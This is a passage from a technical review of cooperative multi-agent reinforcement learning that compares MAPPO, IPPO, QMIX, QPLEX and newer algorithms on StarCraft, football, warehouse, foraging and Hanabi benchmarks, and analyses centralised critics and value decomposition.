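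$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\,\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_j \;-\; \frac{2N\gamma\,\xi\,\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The left side is the change in return for agent $k$'s policy. $U_j$ is the estimated gain from agent $j$'s update, $\xi$ is the largest possible size of an advantage, and $\alpha$ is the total change in all the agents' policies. The penalty grows with $\alpha$, so every agent has to limit its changes, and larger teams need tighter limits.

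The bound is too loose to guarantee anything in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is $198N\xi\alpha$, while the gains total at most $2\xi\alpha$, so the right side is never positive. The link to team size is still useful, and arithmetic supports it. If ten agents each make their chosen action 20% more likely, their joint action becomes $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, times as likely, compared with 1.6 times for increases of 5%. In experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the best clipping range depended strongly on the number of agents.

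### A wider comparison

Yu and colleagues pointed out that IPPO's results in the 2020 study were still worse than QMIX's overall, and that the study covered only SMAC. Their own comparison covered three MPE tasks with ten seeds, 23 SMAC maps with six seeds, six football scenarios with six seeds, and Hanabi with at least three. They reimplemented QMIX and MADDPG and tuned them with a grid search as large as the one for PPO. They also gave on-policy and off-policy methods the same number of steps, up to 10 million in SMAC, so the comparison directly tests the belief that PPO uses samples inefficiently. Papoudakis and colleagues, by contrast, gave on-policy methods ten times as many steps as off-policy ones.

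The table shows median win rates for SMAC and average success rates for football, in per cent.

| Task | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC *3s5z* | 96.9 | 96.9 | 88.3 |
| SMAC *MMM2* | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| SMAC *3s5z_vs_3s6z* | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| SMAC *corridor* | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| SMAC *27m_vs_30m* | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| SMAC *6h_vs_8z* | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 88.0 | – | 8.1 |
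| Football, hard counterattack | 77.4 | – | 3.2 |
| Football, corner | 65.5 | – | 16.1 |

MAPPO's median was at least as high as QMIX's on all 23 maps, and IPPO's on 21. On many maps all three win nearly every battle, so most of the evidence comes from a few hard ones. Some of those results vary widely between seeds. IPPO's standard deviation is 33 percentage points on *6h_vs_8z*, and MAPPO's is 34 on *3s5z_vs_3s6z*. In MPE, MAPPO and QMIX performed about equally well.

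QMIX's low football scores don't represent off-policy methods in general. CDS, an off-policy method that adds its own reward to the one from the game, succeeded in 76.6% of attempts at the three-against-one scenario and almost matched MAPPO in another, at 94.2% against 94.9%. Giving each algorithm a grid search of equal size doesn't guarantee equally good settings, and later tuning of QMIX narrowed the gap on hard SMAC maps. The results refute the claim that PPO needs many more samples, but they don't establish that PPO beats every well-tuned value-based method.

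### Five settings that matter

Yu and colleagues then varied five features of MAPPO to find out which ones its results depend on. They ran most of these tests in SMAC.

As a team improves, the scale of the returns the critic must predict can change drastically, which makes its learning unstable. MAPPO therefore keeps a running average and standard deviation of these targets and trains the critic on standardised values. If the average is −100 and the standard deviation is 25, a target of −150 becomes −2. Standardising made a large difference in Spread, where returns range from below −200 to 0. It improved the final result or reduced the variation between runs on several SMAC maps, and it never made performance worse.

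MAPPO's performance also depends on the critic's input. SMAC provides a global state, but it leaves out details such as which agent the critic is evaluating, which actions that agent can take, and how far it is from its enemies. A critic with only this state did poorly on the harder maps. Concatenating all the agents' observations did even worse, especially with many agents. The best inputs combined the global state with the agent's own observation, and removing duplicated features helped a little more on a few maps. The table above uses the version without duplicates.

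Dead soldiers need special treatment because their observations go blank while the global state continues to change. In most maps they account for about 20% of the steps, too few for the critic to learn to estimate their value accurately. Replacing their input with zeros and an identity label made critics more accurate on most maps and raised win rates.

MAPPO's performance also depends on how much it reuses each batch of data. Researchers who train single agents with PPO often split each batch into 32 or 64 mini-batches and go through it tens of times. With MAPPO, 15 passes led to consistently worse policies on the SMAC maps tested, especially *MMM2* and *corridor*, while 5 or 10 worked well. Leaving the batch whole gave the best result on 22 of the 23 maps, and splitting it into four made MAPPO fail on every map selected for that test. However, more passes sped up learning on the two easiest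 MPE tasks.

Yu and colleagues recommend a clipping range $\epsilon$ below 0.2, the usual value for single agents. At 0.05, MAPPO learned more slowly on several maps, but its final results were consistently high and varied less. At 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it often ended with a worse policy. Fewer passes and tighter clipping both limit how far the policies move from one batch to the next, so these two results fit the idea that PPO works by keeping teammates' behaviour stable. The mini-batch results have a simpler explanation, since a gradient estimated from more data is less noisy.

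The last setting is batch size. In both SMAC and football, MAPPO's final results were poor when the batch was smaller than some critical size, which depends on the task. Increasing the batch beyond that size brought little further improvement and sometimes meant MAPPO needed more steps to reach a good win rate.

Yu and colleagues treat parameter sharing as part of the basic setup, but its effect is as large as that of any of the five. With a separate network for each agent, MAPPO's win rate fell from 90.6% to 13.0% on *MMM2* and from 88.3% to 11.4% on *6h_vs_8z*. PPO's success in these comparisons therefore depends on careful configuration, not on the clipped objective alone.

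The critic's input may also explain MAPPO's poor results in 2020. MAPPO won no battles on *corridor* in the 2020 draft and all of them in the later comparison, with a centralised critic both times, so the failure that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues saw was not a general weakness of centralised critics.

### The theory of centralised critics

A common argument for a centralised critic is that it knows which joint actions are good and can steer the agents towards them. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this doesn't work on average. Once both kinds of critic have converged, a local critic's estimate is the average of the centralised critic's estimates over everything the teammates might have seen and done:

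$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\right].$$

The policy update averages over the same possibilities, so the expected gradient is the same with a centralised or a local critic. In the climbing game, for example, a centralised critic soon learns that the best pair of actions is worth 11. But when the first agent plays its action from that pair, its partner is still acting at random, so the critic returns 11, −30 or 0 with equal probability. The average is −6.3, which is also what a local critic would estimate, so the agent still avoids the action. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the agents settled on an inferior pair. A single controller for both agents always found the best one.

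Lyu and colleagues also proved that the gradient varies at least as much with a centralised critic as with a local one. They illustrate this with a breakfast game, in which one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent chooses at random, a local critic always values cereal at 1.5. A centralised critic values it at 3 with milk and 0 with vodka, so its values also average 1.5 but have a variance of 2.25.

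Both proofs assume that the critics have finished learning, which never happens in practice. The local critic is harder to train because it receives 3 on one occasion and 0 on another for the same input, and its average becomes outdated whenever the partner's behaviour changes. A centralised critic therefore tends to be more accurate, or less biased, but it makes the policy updates noisier. In most of the tasks that Lyu and colleagues tested, the two performed about equally well. The local critic did better in several navigation tasks, and its lead in a pursuit task grew as they enlarged the grid from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12.

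These results don't carry over directly to MAPPO, because they concern critics that score actions and feed those scores straight into the update. PPO's critic only provides a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from an estimate based on the rewards the team received. Those rewards already depend on what the teammates did, so a critic with more information about the teammates can remove some of the noise.

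McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, worked out when this happens in teams where some members learn and others follow fixed policies. In their example, two learners play with four fixed teammates, and the team earns a reward of 1 if all six choose 0 or all six choose 1. The fixed teammates mostly play 0 in half of the episodes and mostly play 1 in the other half. The learners play 0 together 80% of the time. A critic that sees only the learners' histories predicts a reward of 0.30 per round in every episode. A critic that also sees the teammates' histories predicts 0.52 in the first kind of episode and 0.07 in the second. Subtracting the second critic's prediction instead of the first's reduces the variance of the advantage for playing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124.

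More information can also increase the noise. If the learners play 0 only 20% of the time, the team does badly overall in the episodes that favour playing 0, so the critic's forecast moves in the wrong direction for that action and the variance rises to about 0.26. McAlinden and colleagues expect the benefit to outweigh this harm on average, because it is greatest for the actions that a policy chooses most often, but they haven't proved it.

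A centralised critic that is given only the state has a different problem. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a critic can add an arbitrarily large bias to the gradient when agents see only part of the world. Suppose two agents must open one of two doors, with treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other, and they can listen before choosing. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the state is the same before and after, and a critic given only the state gives the agents no credit for what they heard. The paper recommends giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories, which removes the bias.

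*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* connects this with MAPPO's results in SMAC, where the critic did best when given both global and local information. The same weakness might help explain why MAA2C, whose critic is based on the state, did badly on *corridor* in the 2021 comparison.

### Where a centralised critic has helped

In the SMAC results of Yu and colleagues, IPPO and MAPPO are within four percentage points of each other on 22 of the 23 maps. The exception is *27m_vs_30m*, the map with the largest team, where MAPPO won 93.8% of battles and IPPO 69.5%. Team size alone doesn't explain that gap, because both win every battle on *25m*, an easier map with 25 soldiers on each side. The two algorithms tie on *3s5z*, where MAPPO was far ahead in the 2021 comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, so that earlier gap probably came from settings. The football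 results can't show whether a centralised critic helps, because each agent's observation already describes the full state, which makes the two algorithms identical there.

Hanabi is a better test of whether a centralised critic helps. Players can't see their own cards, but MAPPO's critic receives them as input and IPPO's doesn't. The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | VDN |
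|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 21.28 |

The centralised critic makes no real difference with two players, but its advantage grows with each added player and reaches 2.29 points with five. Lyu and colleagues expected the opposite, that local critics would be safer for larger teams. The results may differ from their expectation because PPO uses its critic as a baseline rather than to score actions. PPO's large batches also average out much of the extra noise.

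Recent comparisons suggest that whether a centralised critic helps depends more on hidden information than on the number of agents. In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) built a battle simulator in which soldiers see only a fan-shaped area in front of them and enemies can hide in bushes. They trained IPPO and MAPPO with five seeds on eight scenarios. IPPO won more often in three, including two designed so that local observations would be enough to judge the situation. In two others, where enemies start out of sight, MAPPO's critic predicted returns much more accurately than IPPO's. Smaller prediction errors went with higher returns (a correlation of −0.82), although this doesn't prove that better predictions raised returns.

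Centralised critics have also done well in applied work. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), a study of agents that redistribute resources across a network of centres, MAPPO finished training with an average reward of −5.68 and IPPO with −17.81, but MAPPO's level of service was only 16% higher. *Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL* (2025) studies four-legged robots that pull a load together. With two robots, a critic that had global information predicted returns more accurately and led to higher rewards than separate local critics. That critic also received privileged data from the simulator, so the gain may not come from information about the other robot.

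McAlinden and colleagues tested whether a critic that already sees all the learning agents benefits from also seeing their fixed teammates. They used two algorithms trained with PPO. In Stag Hunt, both algorithms learned faster with the extra information, and one earned significantly higher returns with three of four types of unfamiliar teammate. In a StarCraft battle of eight Marines against nine, the extra information significantly helped one algorithm with all five types of teammate and made no significant difference to the other.

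The agents must still choose their actions separately once training ends, however well informed the critic is. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit with simple Q-learning in a hunting game. Centralised learning helped only when both hunters acted on the best joint action, which decentralised execution rules out.

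## Why does value decomposition fail on some sparse-reward tasks?

In the 2021 comparison, VDN or QMIX was among the best algorithms on four of the five StarCraft tasks. In the warehouse environment, RWARE, robots trained with either method delivered fewer than one shelf per episode, while those trained with MAPPO delivered up to 49. This is odd because a single robot makes each delivery, so the team's reward looks easy to divide. Researchers have blamed the rarity of the rewards, the shorter training of off-policy methods, the restricted form of the team value, and poor exploration, and later experiments offer evidence on all four explanations.

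### Rare rewards

Papoudakis and colleagues argued that value decomposition has trouble learning individual values when they are rarely above zero. QMIX's best return on Tiny 4p was 0.30 shelves per episode. At that rate, a batch of 32 episodes from the replay buffer contains about ten rewarded steps out of 16,000. A network that predicts a value near zero for every action is therefore close to correct on almost every step, but its predictions give the agents no basis for choosing between actions.

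IQL's results are a problem for this explanation. IQL has no team value to decompose, yet its agents delivered about as few shelves as VDN's. Rare rewards may well be the cause, but they seem to hurt Q-learning in general, not only the step of dividing the reward.

Papadopoulos and colleagues dispute the explanation, citing their 2025 comparison, which includes QPLEX, a more flexible successor to QMIX. The table shows average returns for two value decomposition methods and two actor-critic methods. LBF returns are the share of food collected, and RWARE returns are the number of shelves delivered per episode.

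| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBF *2s-8x8-3p-2f* | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| LBF *2s-9x9-3p-2f* | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| LBF *2s-12x12-2p-2f* | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| LBF *4s-11x11-3p-2f* | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LBF *7s-20x20-5p-3f* | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| LBF *8s-25x25-8p-5f* | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| LBF *7s-30x30-7p-4f* | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
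| RWARE *tiny-2ag-hard* | 0.00 | 0.61 | 2.25 | 2.91 |
| RWARE *tiny-4ag-hard* | 0.00 | 11.73 | 6.87 | 17.10 |
| RWARE *small-4ag-hard* | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.38 | 4.14 |

Value decomposition can learn from sparse rewards. In *2s-8x8-3p-2f*, QMIX collected 94% of the food even though three agents with a narrow view have to load every item together. Papadopoulos and colleagues also point to QPLEX's result on *tiny-4ag-hard*, but this is weaker evidence. QPLEX delivered 11.73 ± 10.81 shelves, so some runs probably delivered very little. Their Pressure Plate example doesn't support the argument, because the reward depends at every step on each agent's distance from its plate.

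On the two smallest grids, QMIX's return fell from 0.94 at 8 by 8 squares to zero at 9 by 9, although the larger grid has only 27% more squares. Rewards are harder to find on the larger grid, but no harder to divide among the three agents. Such a sharp drop suggests that a run never starts learning unless it finds enough rewards early in training.

### Training length

QMIX failed in RWARE even when it had as many training steps as the on-policy methods. In 2021, off-policy methods had only a tenth as many steps as on-policy ones, and therefore far fewer chances to deliver a shelf by chance. In 2025, every algorithm had 40 million steps, and QMIX still delivered at most 0.01 shelves per episode. It wasn't short of updates either, since it updated after every episode, while MAPPO collected ten episodes before each round of updates. QMIX also collected almost nothing on the three largest LBF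 grids, where all algorithms had 10 million steps.

The 2025 study used the hard versions of the tasks, which have fewer requested shelves, so it isn't an exact repeat of the 2021 experiment with longer training. MAPPO trained for 40 million steps in both studies, but its return on the tiny map with four robots was 49.42 in 2021 and 17.10 in 2025.

QMIX also ran with default settings, which may matter more. Its agents start by choosing every action at random. The default settings cut the random share to 5% over the first 50,000 steps, which is 100 warehouse episodes, or about 0.1% of the run. Agents that haven't learned anything from a delivery by then spend the rest of training mostly taking the actions their untrained networks rate highest. QMIX beat IPPO on RWARE in one 2025 report, so the failure isn't inevitable, but longer training alone doesn't prevent it.

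### What the team value can represent

VDN's team value is a sum of individual values, and many reward tables don't have that form. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out what such a sum converges to when it can't fit the targets exactly. They assumed that the agents choose independently and try every action. Each agent's value for an action is then the average target over everything its teammates do, minus a share of the overall average. For two agents in a matrix game, the fitted team value is

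$$Q_{tot}(a_1,a_2) = \bar r_1(a_1) + \bar r_2(a_2) - \bar r,$$

where $\bar r_1(a_1)$ is the average reward in the first agent's row, $\bar r_2(a_2)$ is the average in the second agent's column, and $\bar r$ is the average of the whole table.

The climbing game shows how badly this can go. If all nine pairs of actions are equally common in the data, the row and column averages are what each agent earns against a random partner. The highest are 3.7 for the first agent's A and 1.7 for the second agent's C, and the overall average is −3.4. The fitted value of the pair (A, C) is therefore 3.7 + 1.7 + 3.4 = 8.8. The full set of fitted values is:

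| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| **B** | −10.6 | −9.9 | −2.6 |
| **C** | −9.2 | −8.6 | −1.2 |

The agents choose (A, C), which has a true reward of 5, and the fit assigns −9.2 to (C, A), which has a true reward of 11. VDN and QMIX both averaged 175 on this game in 2021. The spread of their results is consistent with one run converging to the best pair, two to (B, B) and two to (A, C).

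But the fit depends on the data. Suppose the first agent already plays C 90% of the time, the second plays A 90% of the time, and each splits the rest equally between its other two actions. The first agent's averages for A, B and C become 0.55, −26.65 and 8.40, and the second agent's become 8.40, −26.35 and 0.25. The same additive formula now picks the best pair. More generally, Wang and colleagues proved that when each observation reveals the state and the agents rarely act at random, VDN has at least one stable solution that produces the best policy. VDN may not reach that solution, however. They also built a two-state task in which VDN's estimates grow without limit when the data come from random actions.

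QMIX has a similar weakness. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) describe a game in which the reward is 12 if both agents choose their first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX may learn a value of −12 for the best pair of actions and choose a pair that earns 0 instead. When they changed the penalty from −12 to −0.5, QMIX found the best pair, so the monotonicity constraint does most harm when failed attempts to coordinate are heavily penalized.

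Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, loosened the constraint as far as decentralised execution allows. QPLEX splits each agent's action value into two parts. One is $V_i$, the value of the agent's best action. The other is the advantage $A_i$, which is zero for the best action and zero or negative for the rest. QPLEX rescales both with information about the whole team and then combines them:

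$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i V_i(\mathbf{h}) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,A_i(\mathbf{h},a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ can depend on the joint action, unlike QMIX's mixing weights. The $\lambda_i$ are always positive, so no joint action can score higher than the one in which every agent takes its own best action. The values of other joint actions can vary freely below that maximum.

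In the climbing game, for example, the $V_i$ can add up to 11, and each action outside the best pair can have an advantage of −1. At (C, B) only the second agent deviates, and a weight of 41 gives the correct value of 11 − 41 = −30. At (B, B) both deviate, and weights that add up to 4 give the correct value of 7. Suitable weights exist for the other pairs, so QPLEX can represent the table exactly. In a similar game with uniform data, QPLEX found the best pair, while VDN and QMIX converged to a worse one. In StarCraft, QPLEX's win rate averaged over 17 scenarios was at least 10 percentage points above that of every other algorithm tested, including QMIX.

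Hu and colleagues suspected that leads like this one came from better programming choices. They tuned each algorithm's settings in the same way and retested them all on nine of the harder StarCraft maps and a predator-prey game. QMIX had the best average score, at 94.9%. Qatten, which adds an attention mechanism to the mixing step, came second with 92.7%, followed by QPLEX with 92.5%, VDN with 91.2% and WQMIX, which is less restrictive than QMIX, with 90.5%.

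Most of the differences come from *3s5z_vs_3s6z*, one of the two maps used for tuning. QMIX won 75% of its battles there, QPLEX 68%, WQMIX 56% and VDN 43%. On the other eight maps, VDN averaged 96.4% and QMIX 96.8%. Hu and colleagues cut QPLEX's mixing network to about a third of its original size to make the comparison fair, which may have hurt its performance. The results show that QMIX's constraint is not a great handicap in StarCraft, but they don't establish that QMIX is better than QPLEX.

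A further experiment suggests that the constraint can even help. Hu and colleagues built an actor-critic method that did worse when they removed the constraint from its critic. They argue that StarCraft's rewards for damage, kills and victories split naturally among the soldiers, so the constraint mainly rules out wrong answers and speeds up learning. They expect less constrained methods to be more useful in tasks where the agents' interests conflict.

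By this reasoning, QMIX should be able to handle RWARE, where one robot earns each reward and the robots affect one another mainly by blocking corridors or going for the same shelf. In cooperative LBF, a failed attempt to load only wastes a step, so no large penalty distorts the fit. Choosing which of two items to approach is harder to represent, because an agent's best choice depends on where its teammates are going, but QMIX still managed two items on the 8-by-8 grid.

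QPLEX's lead over QMIX in the 2025 warehouse results isn't clear evidence that flexibility matters, because the two algorithms also used different settings. QPLEX's agents reduced their random actions over 200,000 steps, four times as long as QMIX's, and the algorithms used different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. Hu and colleagues found that both settings can have large effects. Lengthening this exploration period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised QMIX's win rate by 38 percentage points on *6h_vs_8z* and by 23 on *3s5z_vs_3s6z*, but lengthening it to a million steps made training collapse.

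### Exploration

Q-learning agents usually explore by taking their preferred action most of the time and a random one otherwise. This works poorly when a reward requires a long sequence of actions that they don't yet prefer. If the random share is 5%, a robot with four actions chooses any particular non-preferred action 1.25% of the time, compared with 25% under fully random action. A delivery that requires ten such actions is then $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, times less likely than under fully random action. The real ratio is smaller because preferences differ between situations and change during training, but reducing randomness before the first successes can clearly make them much less likely.

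Actor-critic methods have some protection against this because their agents draw actions from a policy that starts out close to random. Without any rewards, little pushes the policy towards particular actions, and the bonus for randomness discourages it from favouring any. Papoudakis and colleagues thought that IA2C's random policy was particularly effective in most environments. A random policy isn't enough on its own, because COMA also has one and learned nothing in RWARE.

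Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether better exploration would help. Their method, EMAX, can extend IQL, VDN or QMIX. It trains five value networks instead of one, and during training each agent takes the action with the highest

$$Q^{mean}(h_i,a_i) + \beta\, Q^{std}(h_i,a_i),$$

where the two terms are the average and the standard deviation of the five estimates, and $\beta$ sets how much disagreement counts.

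The five networks' estimates tend to stay different where the reward depends on what teammates do. Walking across an empty grid never earns a reward, so the estimates for it soon converge. Trying to load a heavy item only sometimes earns one, so the estimates for it continue to differ. Suppose loading has an average estimate of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while walking away has 0.3 and 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, loading scores 0.5 and walking away 0.35, so the agent keeps trying to load. EMAX also uses the average of the five networks in its training targets, which makes the targets less noisy, and it chooses actions in tests by majority vote.

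Schäfer and colleagues compared IQL, VDN and QMIX with and without EMAX on 21 tasks, with five runs each. With EMAX, final returns rose on average by 60% for IQL, 47% for VDN and 538% for QMIX. QMIX's increase is so large partly because it earned no reward on several tasks without EMAX.

In LBF, EMAX helped QMIX greatly and the other two algorithms only a little. In one LBF task, agents with EMAX stayed closer to food and tried to load more often when an item needed several agents. EMAX also improved all three algorithms in MPE, especially on Spread.

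On RWARE, EMAX raised IQL's final returns by 330% and VDN's by 252%. IQL with EMAX beat every other algorithm, including IPPO and MAPPO, on the four tasks with larger warehouses, while MAPPO was best on the two with smaller warehouses. Q-learning can therefore work well with sparse rewards, with or without value decomposition.

QMIX failed to learn in RWARE even with EMAX. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that QMIX struggles with the sparsest LBF tasks because its mixing network receives all the agents' observations and has few rewards to learn from. The same could be true in RWARE, where four robots' observations total 284 numbers, most of them zero. VDN, which has no mixing network, improved with EMAX. However, QPLEX also uses joint information and made some deliveries in 2025, so a large input can't be the whole explanation.

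EMAX changes the training targets as well as improving exploration. When Schäfer and colleagues restored ordinary random exploration, returns fell clearly in an LBF task but hardly changed in Spread. When they restored the ordinary training targets instead, results got worse in both. They didn't run these tests in RWARE, so steadier training may account for part of the gain there. Poor exploration is still the best-supported explanation for why IQL and VDN fail in RWARE, while QMIX seems to have an additional problem.

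### Larger teams

Value decomposition also did badly with larger teams in 2025, even when rewards were frequent. Papadopoulos and colleagues report these average returns, where values closer to zero are better:

| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, 4 agents | −1,278 | −767 | −1,190 | −971 |
| Spread, 5 agents | −2,531 | −1,801 | −2,313 | −1,910 |
| Spread, 8 agents | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 |
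| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −211 | −652 | −282 | −136 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −3,462 | −5,184 | −547 | −494 |

QPLEX is the best of these four algorithms in Spread with four or five agents and by far the worst with eight, although its results with eight vary widely. In Spread, an agent's best landmark depends on where its teammates go, so a flexible team value should help. But QPLEX's weights depend on the joint action, and the number of joint actions grows from 625 with four agents to 390,625 with eight, so QPLEX may have too much to learn in the largest task. Results across team sizes aren't fully comparable, because QMIX, MAA2C and MAPPO used separate networks for each agent in the two smaller tasks and a shared network in the largest.

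Value decomposition can work with large teams. After tuning by Hu and colleagues, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX all reached a win rate of 100% on *27m_vs_30m*, a StarCraft map with 27 agents. Pressure Plate may be harder because its agents depend more on one another. A StarCraft soldier earns reward for the team whenever it damages an enemy, whereas an agent in Pressure Plate can't get past a door unless a particular teammate holds it open. A team of six has to open more doors in the right order than a team of four, so exploration may matter in Pressure Plate too, even though rewards are frequent.

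The effects of exploration and team size are hardest to separate on the large LBF grids. Seven agents on a 30-by-30 grid have to find food in 14 times the area of the 8-by-8 grid and then act together in larger groups. MAA2C collected 71% of the food there and QMIX 6%, but the team and the grid grew together, so it's unclear which caused the gap.

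## Do newer algorithms hold up outside the benchmarks they were built on?

Researchers usually test new cooperative algorithms on SMAC or Google Research Football, where the team plays against scripted opponents. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspected that many algorithms had become too specialised for these two benchmarks. Warehouse robots, for example, don't need to survive an enemy attack. Their 2025 comparison therefore tests 11 algorithms on 21 tasks without opponents: seven in LBF, three each in RWARE, Spread, Overcooked and PettingZoo, and two in Pressure Plate.

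Four of the algorithms are QMIX, COMA, MAA2C and MAPPO, which Papoudakis and colleagues tested in 2021. The other seven are QPLEX and six that this section introduces. On each task, all algorithms trained for the same number of steps, mostly with default or published settings. The four older algorithms may have had an advantage because their default settings come from EPyMARL, which grew out of a study that used MPE, LBF and RWARE.

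### What the newer algorithms add

HAPPO updates its agents' policies one after another in random order, rather than all at once as MAPPO does, and each update takes the earlier ones into account. In theory, this guarantees that the team's return never falls from one round of updates to the next. HAPPO was also the only algorithm in the comparison that used a separate network for each agent on every task.

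MAT-DEC is a decentralised version of the Multi-Agent Transformer, a sequence model described below. Its critic is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and takes the whole team's observations as input. Each agent's policy is a plain feed-forward network whose only input is that agent's observation.

The remaining four add an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the algorithm generates itself to encourage exploration. EOI trains a classifier to predict which agent an observation came from and gives an agent a bonus when the classifier identifies it correctly, which pushes the agents into different roles. CDS also rewards agents for behaving differently, but ensures they still share their most useful experience. EMC rewards curiosity with a bonus for situations in which an agent's action values are hard to predict. MASER selects past observations with high action values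 from the replay buffer as subgoals and rewards agents for getting closer to them.

| Algorithm | Built on | Where its inventors tested it |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | PPO | SMAC, simulated robots |
| MAT-DEC | PPO, with a Transformer critic | SMAC, football, simulated robots |
| CDS | QPLEX | SMAC, football |
| EOI | MAA2C | Football, MAgent (large grid battles) |
| EMC | QPLEX | SMAC |
| MASER | QMIX | SMAC |

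### Foraging and warehouse results

The table compares the six newer algorithms with MAA2C and MAPPO by food collected in LBF and shelves delivered in RWARE.

| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-DEC | CDS | EOI | EMC | MASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBF *2s-8x8-3p-2f* | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LBF *2s-12x12-2p-2f* | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
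| LBF *7s-20x20-5p-3f* | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LBF *8s-25x25-8p-5f* | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| LBF *7s-30x30-7p-4f* | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| RWARE *tiny-2ag-hard* | 2.25 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 6.58 | 1.66 | 0.00 |
| RWARE *tiny-4ag-hard* | 6.87 | 17.10 | 24.07 | 27.85 | 27.37 | 12.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
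| RWARE *small-4ag-hard* | 1.38 | 4.14 | 9.69 | 0.00 | 4.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

HAPPO, MAT-DEC and CDS do best in the warehouse overall, but none of them leads on all three tasks. MAT-DEC has the highest return on the tiny map with four robots but delivers nothing on the small map. The order reverses on the large LBF grids, where MAA2C, the simplest algorithm in the table, collects between half and three quarters of the food, while HAPPO and CDS collect none.

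The two environments reward different behaviour, which may explain part of the reversal. Warehouse robots can deliver alone, so spreading out helps. Cooperative LBF requires agents to load together, so a bonus for behaving differently from each other could pull them apart. Papadopoulos and colleagues give this explanation for EOI, which does much worse than MAA2C, the algorithm it extends. The explanation would also fit CDS, but not HAPPO, which has no such bonus. HAPPO's separate networks each learn from a single agent's experience, which could slow learning when rewards are rare, but they did not hold it back in the warehouse.

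The CDS results also support the view that poor exploration is a large part of why Q-learning methods fail in RWARE. On the tiny map with four robots, CDS delivered 27 shelves, compared with 12 for QPLEX, the algorithm it extends. CDS did better even though its agents reduced their random actions as quickly as QMIX's, while QPLEX's agents explored at random for longer.

EMC and MASER often did worse than the algorithms they extend. On *tiny-4ag-hard*, EMC delivered no shelves, while QPLEX, which it extends, delivered 11.73. Papadopoulos and colleagues blame both methods' use of action values to guide exploration. When agents rarely receive a reward, those values are mostly noise, and the exploration bonuses lead the agents towards irrelevant goals.

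This can't fully explain MASER's results, because MASER also failed where QMIX found plenty of rewards. On *2s-12x12-2p-2f*, QMIX collected 89% of the food and MASER 1%. MASER's settings came from its inventors' experiments, which were all in StarCraft, and a bonus that works there may be too large or too small for LBF. The comparison therefore shows that these methods do not transfer with their published settings, but not how well they would do after tuning.

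MASER's one success was in Pressure Plate with four agents, where it had the best return of any algorithm, −88 compared with MAPPO's −136. With six agents, its return fell to −5,257, while MAPPO's was −494.

### Image tasks and Overcooked

In the image tasks, some of the strongest algorithms from LBF are among the weakest:

| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-DEC | CDS | EOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
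| Pistonball | 991.6 | 991.5 | 990.8 | 990.7 | 983.6 | 982.6 | 415.8 | 948.4 |
| Cooperative Pong | 199.6 | 197.8 | −0.3 | 13.2 | 25.6 | 200.0 | 197.1 | −1.6 |
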